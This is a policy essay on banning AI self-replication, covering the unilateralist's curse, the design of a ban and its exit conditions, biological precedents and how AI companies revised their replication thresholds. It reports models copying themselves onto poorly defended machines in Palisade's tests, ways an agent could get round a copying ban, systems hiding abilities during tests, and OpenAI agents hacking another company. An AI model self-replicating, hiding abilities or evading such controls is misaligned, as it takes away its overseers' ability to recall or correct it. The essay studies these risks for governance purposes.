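In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, had a dozen or two rabbits brought over from England. He reportedly said that a few could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have released rabbits but had not. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the story to illustrate what happens when any member of a group can take a step that affects everybody. Even if they all want the best for everybody and judge as carefully as they can, a harmful step will go ahead if just one of them wrongly thinks it is worthwhile.

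Suppose that each of N actors has an independent chance w of making this mistake. The chance that at least one of them makes it is

1 − (1 − w)ᴺ.

If ten actors each have an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 20 actors it is about 64%. To reduce the group's risk to 5%, each of the ten would have to reduce its own chance of error to about 0.5%.

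In this model, the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, and the more estimates there are, the further the highest is likely to be above the truth. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The actors can correct for it without talking to each other, by requiring stronger evidence before they act. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues measure the value of a step in units of the typical error in estimating it. If only one person can act, they should go ahead if their estimate is above zero, but if four people can act, each should go ahead only if their estimate is above 1.

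Irreversibility makes the problem more serious. When people can undo a step, the group may waste effort reversing it or fighting over it, but it can usually recover. In the worked example, if replication is harmful and nobody can recall the copies, a 40% chance of release means an expected loss of 200, compared with 25 for a single actor. The other nine actors also lose whatever they hoped to gain by waiting, because they can still learn whether replication is harmful but can no longer act on the answer.

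The unilateralist's curse is a good reason for countries to share a rule. If each country decides for itself, the one with the most favourable view of replication is the most likely to permit it, and the rest have to live with the copies. But the shared rule needn't be a ban. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that the actors pool their evidence, defer to an existing institution or take a vote. If ten actors voted and needed six in favour, the chance of a wrong decision to proceed would fall to about three in a million, from 40% when any one of them can proceed alone.

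That figure assumes the actors make mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same faulty test, they would tend to be wrong together, and a vote would be no safer than a single decision. The 40% would also be too high, since ten actors who always agree are no more likely to err than one. AI developers who use similar tests on similar models probably fall somewhere between independence and constant agreement.

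A ban that ends only when every party agrees replaces one form of the curse with its reverse, because a single mistaken party can keep the ban in force. Suppose that replication proves safe, and that each of ten countries can veto lifting the ban and has a 5% chance of wrongly doing so. The ban then has a 40% chance of outlasting its usefulness. Bostrom and colleagues give the UN Security Council as an example of such a veto, since any of its five permanent members can block a resolution.

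*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history has tended to favour people who acted alone. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War known as the Pentagon Papers. Most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have been too obedient for other reasons. The objection is weaker for self-replication because a developer who thinks the rule is mistaken can publish their argument or run a contained test without releasing anything, whereas Ellsberg could make his point only by leaking.

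A shared rule does less to stop people who don't care whether they do harm. A criminal who wants AI copies to spread isn't making an error of judgement, so neither a vote nor a ban will change their mind, though penalties might.

### The act, the ability or the missing approval

So far "a ban" could mean any of three prohibitions, and they differ a good deal in what they would stop.

| What the ban covers | What it catches | What it misses | What it stops needlessly |
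|---|---|---|---|
| The act: no AI system may set up a copy of itself | Every copy that a system makes, with or without approval | Systems that could copy themselves but haven't yet; copies that people make | Agents that start approved copies on a company's own servers; contained tests |
| The ability: nobody may build or keep a system that could copy itself unaided | Dangerous systems before the first copy exists | Systems that hide the ability during tests or gain it later from new tools | Useful agents that install software and manage servers |
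| The unapproved act: no AI system may copy itself without human approval | Escapes, and agents that exceed their instructions | Harmful copies that somebody approved carelessly or for criminal purposes | Emergency copying when no human is available |

Irreversibility is a reason to prefer a ban on the ability to self-replicate over a ban on unapproved copying. Inspectors can discover an unapproved copy only once it exists, and if they can't then remove it, the ban on copying has already failed. A ban on the ability applies earlier, while the system is still on its developer's machines.

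One argument against banning the ability to self-replicate is that companies would have to remove skills that make their agents useful. The ban would also come too late for models whose weights are already public. In Palisade's tests, small Qwen models with public weights copied themselves onto poorly defended machines, and no government can recover every downloaded copy. The ban would therefore apply mainly to new models, and it would have to specify how well defended the target machine must be before a model counts as able to copy itself.

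Negotiators would struggle to find existing national practice to copy for the red-line areas with the most severe potential harm. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the international debate is mostly about capabilities, with developers expected to show, before a model reaches the market, that it lacks a named capability. National rules in the jurisdictions it surveyed don't fit this approach well. Workshops for the Global Call have converged on six areas for red lines, including loss of control, where self-replication would naturally belong.

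A regulator could combine the two approaches by forbidding only unapproved copying and treating a model's ability to copy itself as a reason for closer inspection. A model that passes a replication test would need stronger isolation and better records, but its developer could still sell it. These rules wouldn't stop a careless manager from approving a copy, so the regulator would also have to specify who may approve copies and limit how many one approval covers.

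### Is the line in the right place?

The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed saw three difficulties with red lines, though some supported the idea. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk that people worry about. They also thought that governments would find compliance hard to verify and that nobody knows when to impose the line. Their example was AI that improves itself, but self-replication has the same difficulties to some degree.

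Self-replication is hard to define precisely. In Palisade's highest-scoring runs, Claude Opus 4.6 installed a Qwen model, which is not a copy of itself. An agent might also rent a second machine and connect it to its developer's paid service, so that a second agent works there without any weights being moved. Or it might train a smaller model to imitate it. A ban on exact copies would miss all three cases, but a ban on anything similar would also cover a lot of routine software. Still, investigators can usually establish whether a particular file is running on a particular computer, whereas most dangerous abilities are harder to verify.

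People could also cross the line in small steps without noticing. A manager might approve one copy, then any copy on a certain network, then any copy that a task requires. Each step resembles the one before, but by the end, human approval restricts very little. A rule can guard against this by making each approval expire or limiting it to a named machine.

Gradual progress is a bigger problem for the rival proposal, which draws the line at recursive self-improvement. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that such self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic". It also cites Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On his scale of AI adoption, Cherny placed Anthropic on the third step and "pushing toward 4", the step at which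 AI launches most of the agents itself. Nobody could name the day on which the company moved from ordinary automation to self-improvement.

Others doubt that "recursive self-improvement" is clear enough to regulate. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" refers to. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, discusses how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine development in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, argues that the danger lies in losing human control, not in crossing the threshold itself. Scribner also cites an OpenAI employee who describes AI systems running experiments under human direction. A ban on unapproved self-improvement would presumably allow such experiments, just as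 a ban on unapproved copying allows a company to add servers.

Campaigners want a red line at self-improvement because they think it would lead quickly to systems that people can't control. On 18 November the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accused Anthropic of racing towards it. If campaigners are right about the speed, a red line at self-replication could come too late or be irrelevant, because a company can improve its models rapidly without any of them leaving its servers.

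Another rival proposal is to set the red line at superintelligence. Critics of the Global Call have argued that if AI systems surpassed humans as far as humans surpass other animals, separate bans on weapons use or self-replication would do little to restrain them. Scher and colleagues agree that the irreversible danger comes from superintelligence, since they expect humanity to survive most other AI disasters. On their view, the irreversibility argument is sound, but campaigners for a replication ban should apply it to superintelligence instead.

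The Global Call's organisers reply that people also need a line at the systems that come before superintelligence, which is why their examples include self-improvement. They doubt that there will be a sudden jump or a clear warning, so people could pass the point of no return without realising it, and a line is useful only if it comes before that point. This reply is reasonable, but the line then has to forbid something that isn't yet dangerous, and critics can ask how far ahead of the danger it should be. The organisers accept that some red lines could do more harm than good, and that a ban on models at the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, would probably have been a mistake.

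Scher and colleagues face the same problem, because nobody can inspect a model for superintelligence before it exists. They would instead limit the computing power that developers use for training. Their draft agreement forbids training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². They admit that nobody knows how much computing power would produce a dangerous model, and that better algorithms will let developers train more capable models within any given limit. They therefore set the limit below what some existing models needed for training, and also restrict research.

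Each of these red lines is a proxy for a danger that is hard to measure. Self-replication is a useful proxy because an observer can usually tell whether it has happened. But how closely it is linked to catastrophe depends on the model, and a very capable one might do enormous damage without spreading beyond a single data centre.

### Can evidence lift the ban?

A ban that lasts until researchers can show that replication is safe may be as strict today as a permanent ban. Under either, developers may not make unapproved copies, and no company can buy an exception. The two differ only if good evidence arrives. In the worked example, a regulator who expects a perfect test gets 90 from a ban that evidence can lift and 0 from a permanent one.

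Campaigners for AI limits have often asked for limits that could be lifted under certain conditions. The 2025 statement on superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues quote, called for a prohibition that would end only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and control it, and the public strongly supported building it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how a treaty could word such a condition. He examined eight international agreements, on subjects from warships to the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most only set out how a single country may leave.

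Finke compares several exit conditions by how well they track the real risk and how easily everyone can check them. A fixed end date is easy to check but has little to do with safety. Progress in safety research and in society's preparations tracks the risk much better, but experts may disagree about whether there has been enough. A treaty with no exit condition falls in between on tracking the risk, because it deals with the danger but may continue after the danger has gone. Finke adds that companies would work hard to satisfy any condition on paper, and that others might try to keep the limits in place after AI had become safe.

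This gives supporters of a permanent ban an argument that the calculations have so far left out. Suppose that a perfect test is coming, but there is a chance m that lobbying gets the ban lifted before anyone has the results. If L is 5,000, lifting it on today's estimates has an expected value of 90 − 500 = −410. A ban with an exit is then worth

90(1 − m) − 410m = 90 − 500m,

and a permanent ban, worth nothing, is better if m is above 18%. If L is 50,000, it is better once m passes 1.8%. With L at 500, the exit is always worth having, because even permission on today's estimates has a positive value.

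Irreversibility matters here because a government that lifts the ban by mistake can't correct the error by restoring it. But the case for permanence also depends on distrusting future decision makers, and on the permanent ban being harder to remove than the conditional one. Treaties can make a ban only somewhat harder to remove. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty that says nothing about its end can normally be ended only by all the parties together. But countries tend to keep a way out even when they agree to an unlimited term. For example, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had no end date, and the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

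Finke suggests that some restrictions might not need an exit, because they target the danger itself instead of a stand-in such as computing power. One of his examples is a limit on AI systems that can replicate autonomously. But replication is also a stand-in, for what the copies might do and the risk that nobody could remove them. Both could change as models and defences change. If replication were itself the danger, this would be the strongest argument for a permanent red line. Finke also notes that nobody knows how to specify such abilities in a way that developers couldn't get around.

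For his own example, a limit on computing power, he recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties can't agree on the conditions by then, they may extend the limits for two years or let them end. A country could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

The choice of what happens when talks fail needs more care when the banned act can't be undone. If the ban lapses by default, one country can bring about an irreversible release by refusing to agree. If the ban continues by default, that country can prolong it, but the others can lift it at a later meeting. A ban that lasts too long is easier to correct than a release, so the ban should continue by default, and a majority should be able to end it so that no single country has a veto.

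## How have bans on self-copying things been written and revised?

People wrote rules about things that copy themselves long before AI agents could copy themselves. Biologists paused some genetic experiments in 1974, European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops in 1998, and in 2024 a group of scientists asked everyone not to create "mirror" bacteria. AI companies have written and later revised limits on models that can replicate. These four cases differ in what the rule forbade and why, who could lift it, what people learned in the meantime, and what happened afterwards.

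### Recombinant DNA: a pause lifted in stages

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy it. In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. For work with other animal DNA, the letter asked only for caution.

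Nobody had evidence that these experiments would hurt anyone. Berg and his colleagues worried that altered bacteria might escape, multiply and spread among people before anyone understood the danger. They asked for the pause to last until researchers had either evaluated the hazards better or found ways to prevent the spread. They also called for an international meeting early the next year, which gave the pause a review date.

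That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. About 150 people attended, nearly all of them scientists. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and bacteria weakened so that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory. They put off the most dangerous experiments because they thought no existing precaution was good enough.

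In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines. They set four levels of laboratory security and three levels of biological weakening, and banned several classes of experiment, including any deliberate release of the altered organisms into the environment. Researchers who took NIH money had to follow the guidelines, while companies followed them voluntarily.

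Researchers then investigated whether the fears were justified. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of bacteria was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, even with added DNA. The NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and again in the early 1980s. The 1978 revision also let the NIH director make exceptions to the outright bans, after public notice and advice from a committee.

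Release into the environment came last. The NIH approved a field trial of altered bacteria in 1983, but a federal court blocked it in 1984 because the agency had not properly studied the environmental effects. In 1987, a company sprayed such bacteria on a strawberry plot in California. This order fits the reasoning about irreversibility well, because regulators first permitted work they could contain and learned from it before allowing a release they could not undo.

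In 2008, Berg wrote that researchers had carried out countless experiments since Asilomar with no reported incident. The precautions may have prevented accidents, or the experiments may never have been very dangerous. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, came to think the alarm had been a mistake. Even if he was right, the loss from delay (b in the worked example) was small, because the full pause lasted only about seven months. The detailed restrictions that followed lasted much longer and probably caused a larger loss.

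### Genetically modified crops: how much harm is worth waiting to avoid?

European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops after 1998, without any formal decision to do so. In June 1999 five of them, including France and Italy, declared that they would block approvals until the European Union had rules for labelling the crops and tracing them through the food supply. The pause had no review date, and no finding about the safety of a particular crop could have ended it. Approvals resumed in 2004, once the new rules were in force.

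One argument for the pause was that pollen could carry the new genes to wild plants, from which nobody could remove them. The agricultural economist Justus Wesseler applied option-value methods to this problem. Estimating the irreversible harm directly was hopeless, so Wesseler asked how large it would have to be to justify waiting. The answer is a figure called the maximum tolerable irreversible costs, which can be written as

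I* = W/H + S.

Here W is the crop's reversible net benefit, mainly extra profit for farmers, which ends if they stop planting the crop. S is any irreversible benefit, such as avoiding lasting damage because farmers spray less. H is a hurdle rate taken from Dixit and Pindyck's theory of investment. It is greater than 1 because approving the crop today gives up the chance to decide later, and it rises with uncertainty about future benefits. If people think the irreversible costs exceed I*, the government should wait.

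The worked example, which uses invented numbers, can be reversed in the same way to find the largest acceptable expected loss. Under the conventional test, the regulator would accept an expected irreversible loss, pL, of up to b + (1 − p)G = 110. A regulator who can wait to learn the truth should accept no more than b, which is 20. The hurdle rate is therefore 110/20 = 5.5.

In 2004 Matty Demont, Wesseler and Eric Tollens used the method to judge the pause, in an article on sugar beet that tolerates weedkiller. They found that the pause was right if the average household put the possible irreversible costs at about €1 a year or more. Europe gave up about €169 million a year in profits and other reversible benefits, but the figure per household is low because that total is divided among everyone in the EU.

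This doesn't tell a government whether to approve the beet, since somebody still has to decide whether the harm is worth €1, but it makes the disagreement much easier to state. The same question would suit self-replication, where estimates of the harm are even less reliable than estimates of the benefit. But an average doesn't show the worst case. An average cost of €1 could come from a minor nuisance that is certain to happen or from a very small chance of a disaster, and a cautious person would treat these differently.

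During the pause, the British government ran large field trials that compared weedkiller-tolerant crops with ordinary ones. In 2003 the researchers reported fewer weeds, and fewer of some insects, in the modified beet. The weedkiller used with the crop caused this harm, which was mostly reversible because farmers could stop spraying it. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed more than 130 research projects and concluded that genetically modified organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants.

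On paper, EU law was by then a good example of a revisable rule. A 2001 directive requires companies to seek approval for each crop separately, monitor it after release, and renew the approval after at most ten years. In practice, evidence had little effect. From 2015 governments could forbid cultivation for reasons such as farming policy, without showing any risk to health or the environment, and more than half of them did so. When a ban doesn't depend on a claim about danger, evidence of safety is not grounds for lifting it. Such a ban may be a legitimate democratic choice, but quasi-option value doesn't support it.

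### Mirror bacteria: a line drawn in advance

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but life on Earth uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Thirty-eight scientists wrote in *Science* in December 2024 that nobody should try to make one, although they thought the ability to do so was at least ten years away.

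The scientists feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and that few natural predators would control them. If the bacteria escaped, they might spread widely, and nobody could remove them. The scientists did not trust built-in safeguards to prevent this. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders not fund attempts, unless compelling evidence showed that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Researchers could still make mirror-image molecules, which cannot reproduce and may be useful as medicines.

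Drawing the line so early required little sacrifice. No company had a product to withdraw, and most of the expected medical benefits could come from molecules that were still allowed. Some of the scientists had worked towards mirror cells, but they gave up only a research plan. In the worked example's terms, b is close to zero, so even a small chance of a large loss justifies waiting.

The condition for lifting the ban is harder to assess. Researchers can study mirror molecules and test how immune systems respond to them, but they can't observe how a mirror bacterium would spread without making one. The evidence might therefore never be compelling, and a ban that is open to revision in principle could last forever. That would do little harm as long as the benefits of making mirror bacteria stay small.

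During 2025, scientists discussed the proposal at meetings in Paris and Manchester. They disagreed more about which earlier research steps to restrict than about mirror bacteria themselves, because some of that research has other uses. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. At the end of the year, no treaty backed the limit, which still depended on the restraint of scientists and funders.

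AI developers can't copy this approach exactly. A laboratory could build a mirror bacterium only on purpose, through years of work with no other use. An AI model becomes able to replicate as a side effect of getting better at programming and managing servers, which its developer wants. By 2026 some models with public weights could already copy themselves onto poorly defended machines, so it is too late to draw this line in advance for them.

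### AI companies' thresholds

Three leading AI companies began with explicit rules about replication and later moved away from them. Like the Beijing wording, these rules concerned what a model was able to do, but none was a permanent ban.

| Company | Original rule | Later treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: early signs of the ability trigger stronger security, or a pause in training | October 2024: one concern behind a broader checkpoint. February 2026: no threshold or checkpoint |
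| OpenAI | 2023: no further development of a model that can survive and replicate in the wild, unless safeguards lower the risk | April 2025: a subject for research, with no threshold |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: a "critical capability level" for models that can get resources and run more copies of themselves | February 2025: no separate level |

In September 2023 Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments about dangerous abilities. Under the policy, a model counted as showing early signs of self-replication if it passed half of a list of laboratory tasks. Anthropic would then have to protect the weights well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them, and would pause training if that protection wasn't ready. Anthropic deliberately set this threshold low enough that a model reaching it would probably not survive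 long outside the laboratory or overcome even simple measures to stop it stealing its own weights.

The policy also described a model at the next level, which could replicate, gather resources and indefinitely avoid being shut down, but which people could still stop "with focused human intervention". Anthropic was in effect grading replication by how hard recall would be, much like the graded requirements in "What follows if the copies can be partly recalled?" It warned that this description was an early guess, and no later version made replication a formal threshold at that level.

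Anthropic replaced the threshold with a checkpoint in October 2024, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more tests and faster preparation but would not automatically require stronger safeguards. The original threshold had been "motivated by an attempt to establish some threshold" while the company learned more about the threats. Anthropic had come to believe that replication at the level it first considered did not call for the stronger safeguards.

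Option-value reasoning allows this kind of revision, because the company changed a provisional rule when it thought it knew more. But the change log gives only the conclusion, with no test results or estimates of harm that an outsider could check. Anthropic also admitted, in its account of its first year under the policy, that it had already replaced the policy's autonomy tests with others, although on one reading it should have updated the policy first. It considered the new tests better and the risk minimal.

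In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025), the checkpoint was the ability to carry out a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The policy mentioned autonomous replication only in brackets, as an example of other abilities that might deserve similar attention. The complete rewrite of February 2026 removed the checkpoint. It also has no replication threshold, but Anthropic had already dropped that 16 months earlier.

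The 2026 policy gives no specific reason for removing the checkpoint. Anthropic's general explanation is that one company can't control the total risk. If it paused while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore turned many of its stricter commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company also said the burdensome consequences of reaching a threshold had given it an incentive not to admit that a model had done so. Both reasons apply to any strict rule that a company imposes on itself, whether or not AI copies would be hard to recall.

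Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because it no longer implies that it will pause if it can't make them safe. They also point out that the old commitment was weaker than it looked. The 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version also let it do so if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards. On balance, they prefer an honest statement of these limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

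The policy still refers to irreversibility, but in connection with a different danger. One threshold covers AI systems whose sabotage could "irreversibly and substantially" raise the chance of a later global catastrophe, for example by interfering with the training of their successors. Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage would generally mean sabotage that nobody notices. The same idea applies to copies, since defenders can't recall copies they haven't found, but Anthropic doesn't make that connection in the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and was still current in early December, keeps this threshold under a new name and has no entry for replication.

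The practical loss is smaller than this history suggests. Anthropic now has the protection against theft that the 2023 trigger would have required, mainly because of the risk that models could help people make weapons. Zhou and Freeman warned in October 2026 that small models might soon spread between household devices, but their concern included models whose weights other companies had already published, which a threshold in Anthropic's policy would not have restrained. The company did give up a commitment to define stricter safeguards before its own models became able to survive outside its control.

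OpenAI began with the strictest rule, in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). A model had "critical" autonomy if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal human instruction. OpenAI would not develop a model further if it remained at that level after safeguards. OpenAI gave a reason close to irreversibility, that such a model would be very difficult to control and might adapt to attempts to shut it down.

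OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) moved replication to a list of research topics. It now reserved full tracking, with thresholds and required safeguards, for dangers that were plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm was either immediate or impossible to remedy. Copies that nobody can recall seem likely to meet the last condition, but OpenAI said it made the change because its account of how replication would cause harm was "not yet sufficiently mature". It promised more research and said that replication could become a tracked category later.

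With the demotion, OpenAI reversed the usual precautionary argument and treated poor understanding of the danger as a reason for a weaker rule. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that a company can't protect itself by defending only against threats it can describe in detail, least of all against autonomous replication. The objection is strong where harm is irreversible, because the company may learn the missing details too late to act on them. OpenAI could reply that a threshold nobody can measure gives little protection either, but it could have kept the old threshold in force while it worked on a better one.

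OpenAI's rules still cover part of the danger. The 2025 definition of replication excludes harm that depends on abilities in the tracked categories, which include hacking. Copies that spread by breaking into machines, like those in Palisade's experiment, could therefore fall under the cybersecurity rules, which at the critical level require OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Those rules might not cover a model that spread by renting servers with stolen money.

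Events soon tested the cybersecurity rules. After OpenAI's agents hacked another company in July 2026, experts told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, that the models might already have crossed the company's own red line. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber abilities in a coming model, Astra. As the announcement shows, a written threshold gives a company something definite to report. Whether it also restrains the company depends on who decides that the new safeguards are adequate. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leaders decide, with advice from an internal group and oversight from a board committee.

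OpenAI also wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. It sorts the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers, which it describes as mostly exploratory. None of the tiers mentions replication. The closest example, in the highest tier, is a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures".

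Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, set a capability level for models that can acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of themselves on rented hardware. A model that reached this level would need stronger security and checks before release. The versions of February and September 2025 have no separate level for replication. They instead cover whether a model reasons well enough about its own situation to undermine human control. That ability matters for whether a model would try to escape, but testing for it doesn't measure how far the copies could spread.

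### Which rules could be revised for good reasons?

The irreversibility argument supports a rule that is strict now but can change as people learn more. Such a rule needs a way to approve exceptions or lift the ban, a review date, and a statement of the evidence that would change it.

| Rule | Approval route | Review date | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 letter on recombinant DNA | None for single experiments | Meeting planned for early 1975 | Better knowledge of the hazards, or a way to prevent spread |
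| 1976 NIH guidelines | Review by local committees and the NIH, except for forbidden classes | No fixed end date, but a standing committee | Research on risk, with no stated pass mark |
| EU pause on crops, 1998–2004 | None | None | None about safety |
| EU directive of 2001 | One crop at a time | Renewal after at most ten years | New information about risk |
| Mirror-bacteria proposal | None | None | Compelling evidence against extraordinary danger |
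| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Training continues once safeguards are ready | Tests at least every three months | Results on a list of tasks |
| OpenAI's 2023 framework | Development continues once safeguards lower the risk | Frequent updates, with no fixed date | Tests of the model and its safeguards |

The 1974 letter and the NIH guidelines together come closest, because the letter set the conditions and the guidelines supplied the approval route. The EU directive has every feature on paper, but after the later national bans, permission no longer depended on evidence. A review every few years could improve the mirror-bacteria proposal, and its supporters would give up little by adding one. The Beijing wording on AI requires human consent, which provides an approval route, but it has no review date and no test for changing the rule.

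The companies' first policies did well by these standards, and Anthropic's was more specific than any of the biological rules about when to test and what result would count. The companies still dropped their replication thresholds within about two years, before outsiders had seen evidence that replication was harmless or that copies could be recalled. Who judges the evidence also matters, and the table leaves it out. At Anthropic, the chief executive and another senior employee propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust the company set up to represent the public interest. All of them have to consider what rivals are doing.

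Frequent revision is a warning sign only if the changes make the rule easier to satisfy as models approach it. By July 2026, Anthropic's policy had gone through nine versions in less than three years. The April and July versions redefined the threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. The July change ruled out one way of crossing it, in which AI tools merely kept overall progress from slowing down. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which the company still declared that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models, which is appropriate for a danger that may be hard to reverse.

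Asilomar involved a similar conflict of interest, since the scientists who relaxed the rules wanted to do the experiments. It helped that others gained a say. The NIH controlled the funding, published proposed changes in advance and added members from outside the field to its advisory committee, and a court could send a decision back. No outside body has comparable power over whether a company may drop a replication threshold.

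Four cases are too few to show which of these features made the difference, and they were not chosen at random. In none of them had someone released the forbidden thing and then tried and failed to recall it, so they offer no evidence about how well a ban works after a breach. The biological rules also applied to a small number of laboratories that depended on public money and each other's good opinion. A researcher who ignored Berg's letter in 1974 risked their career, whereas someone who downloads an AI model and tells it to spread may never be identified.
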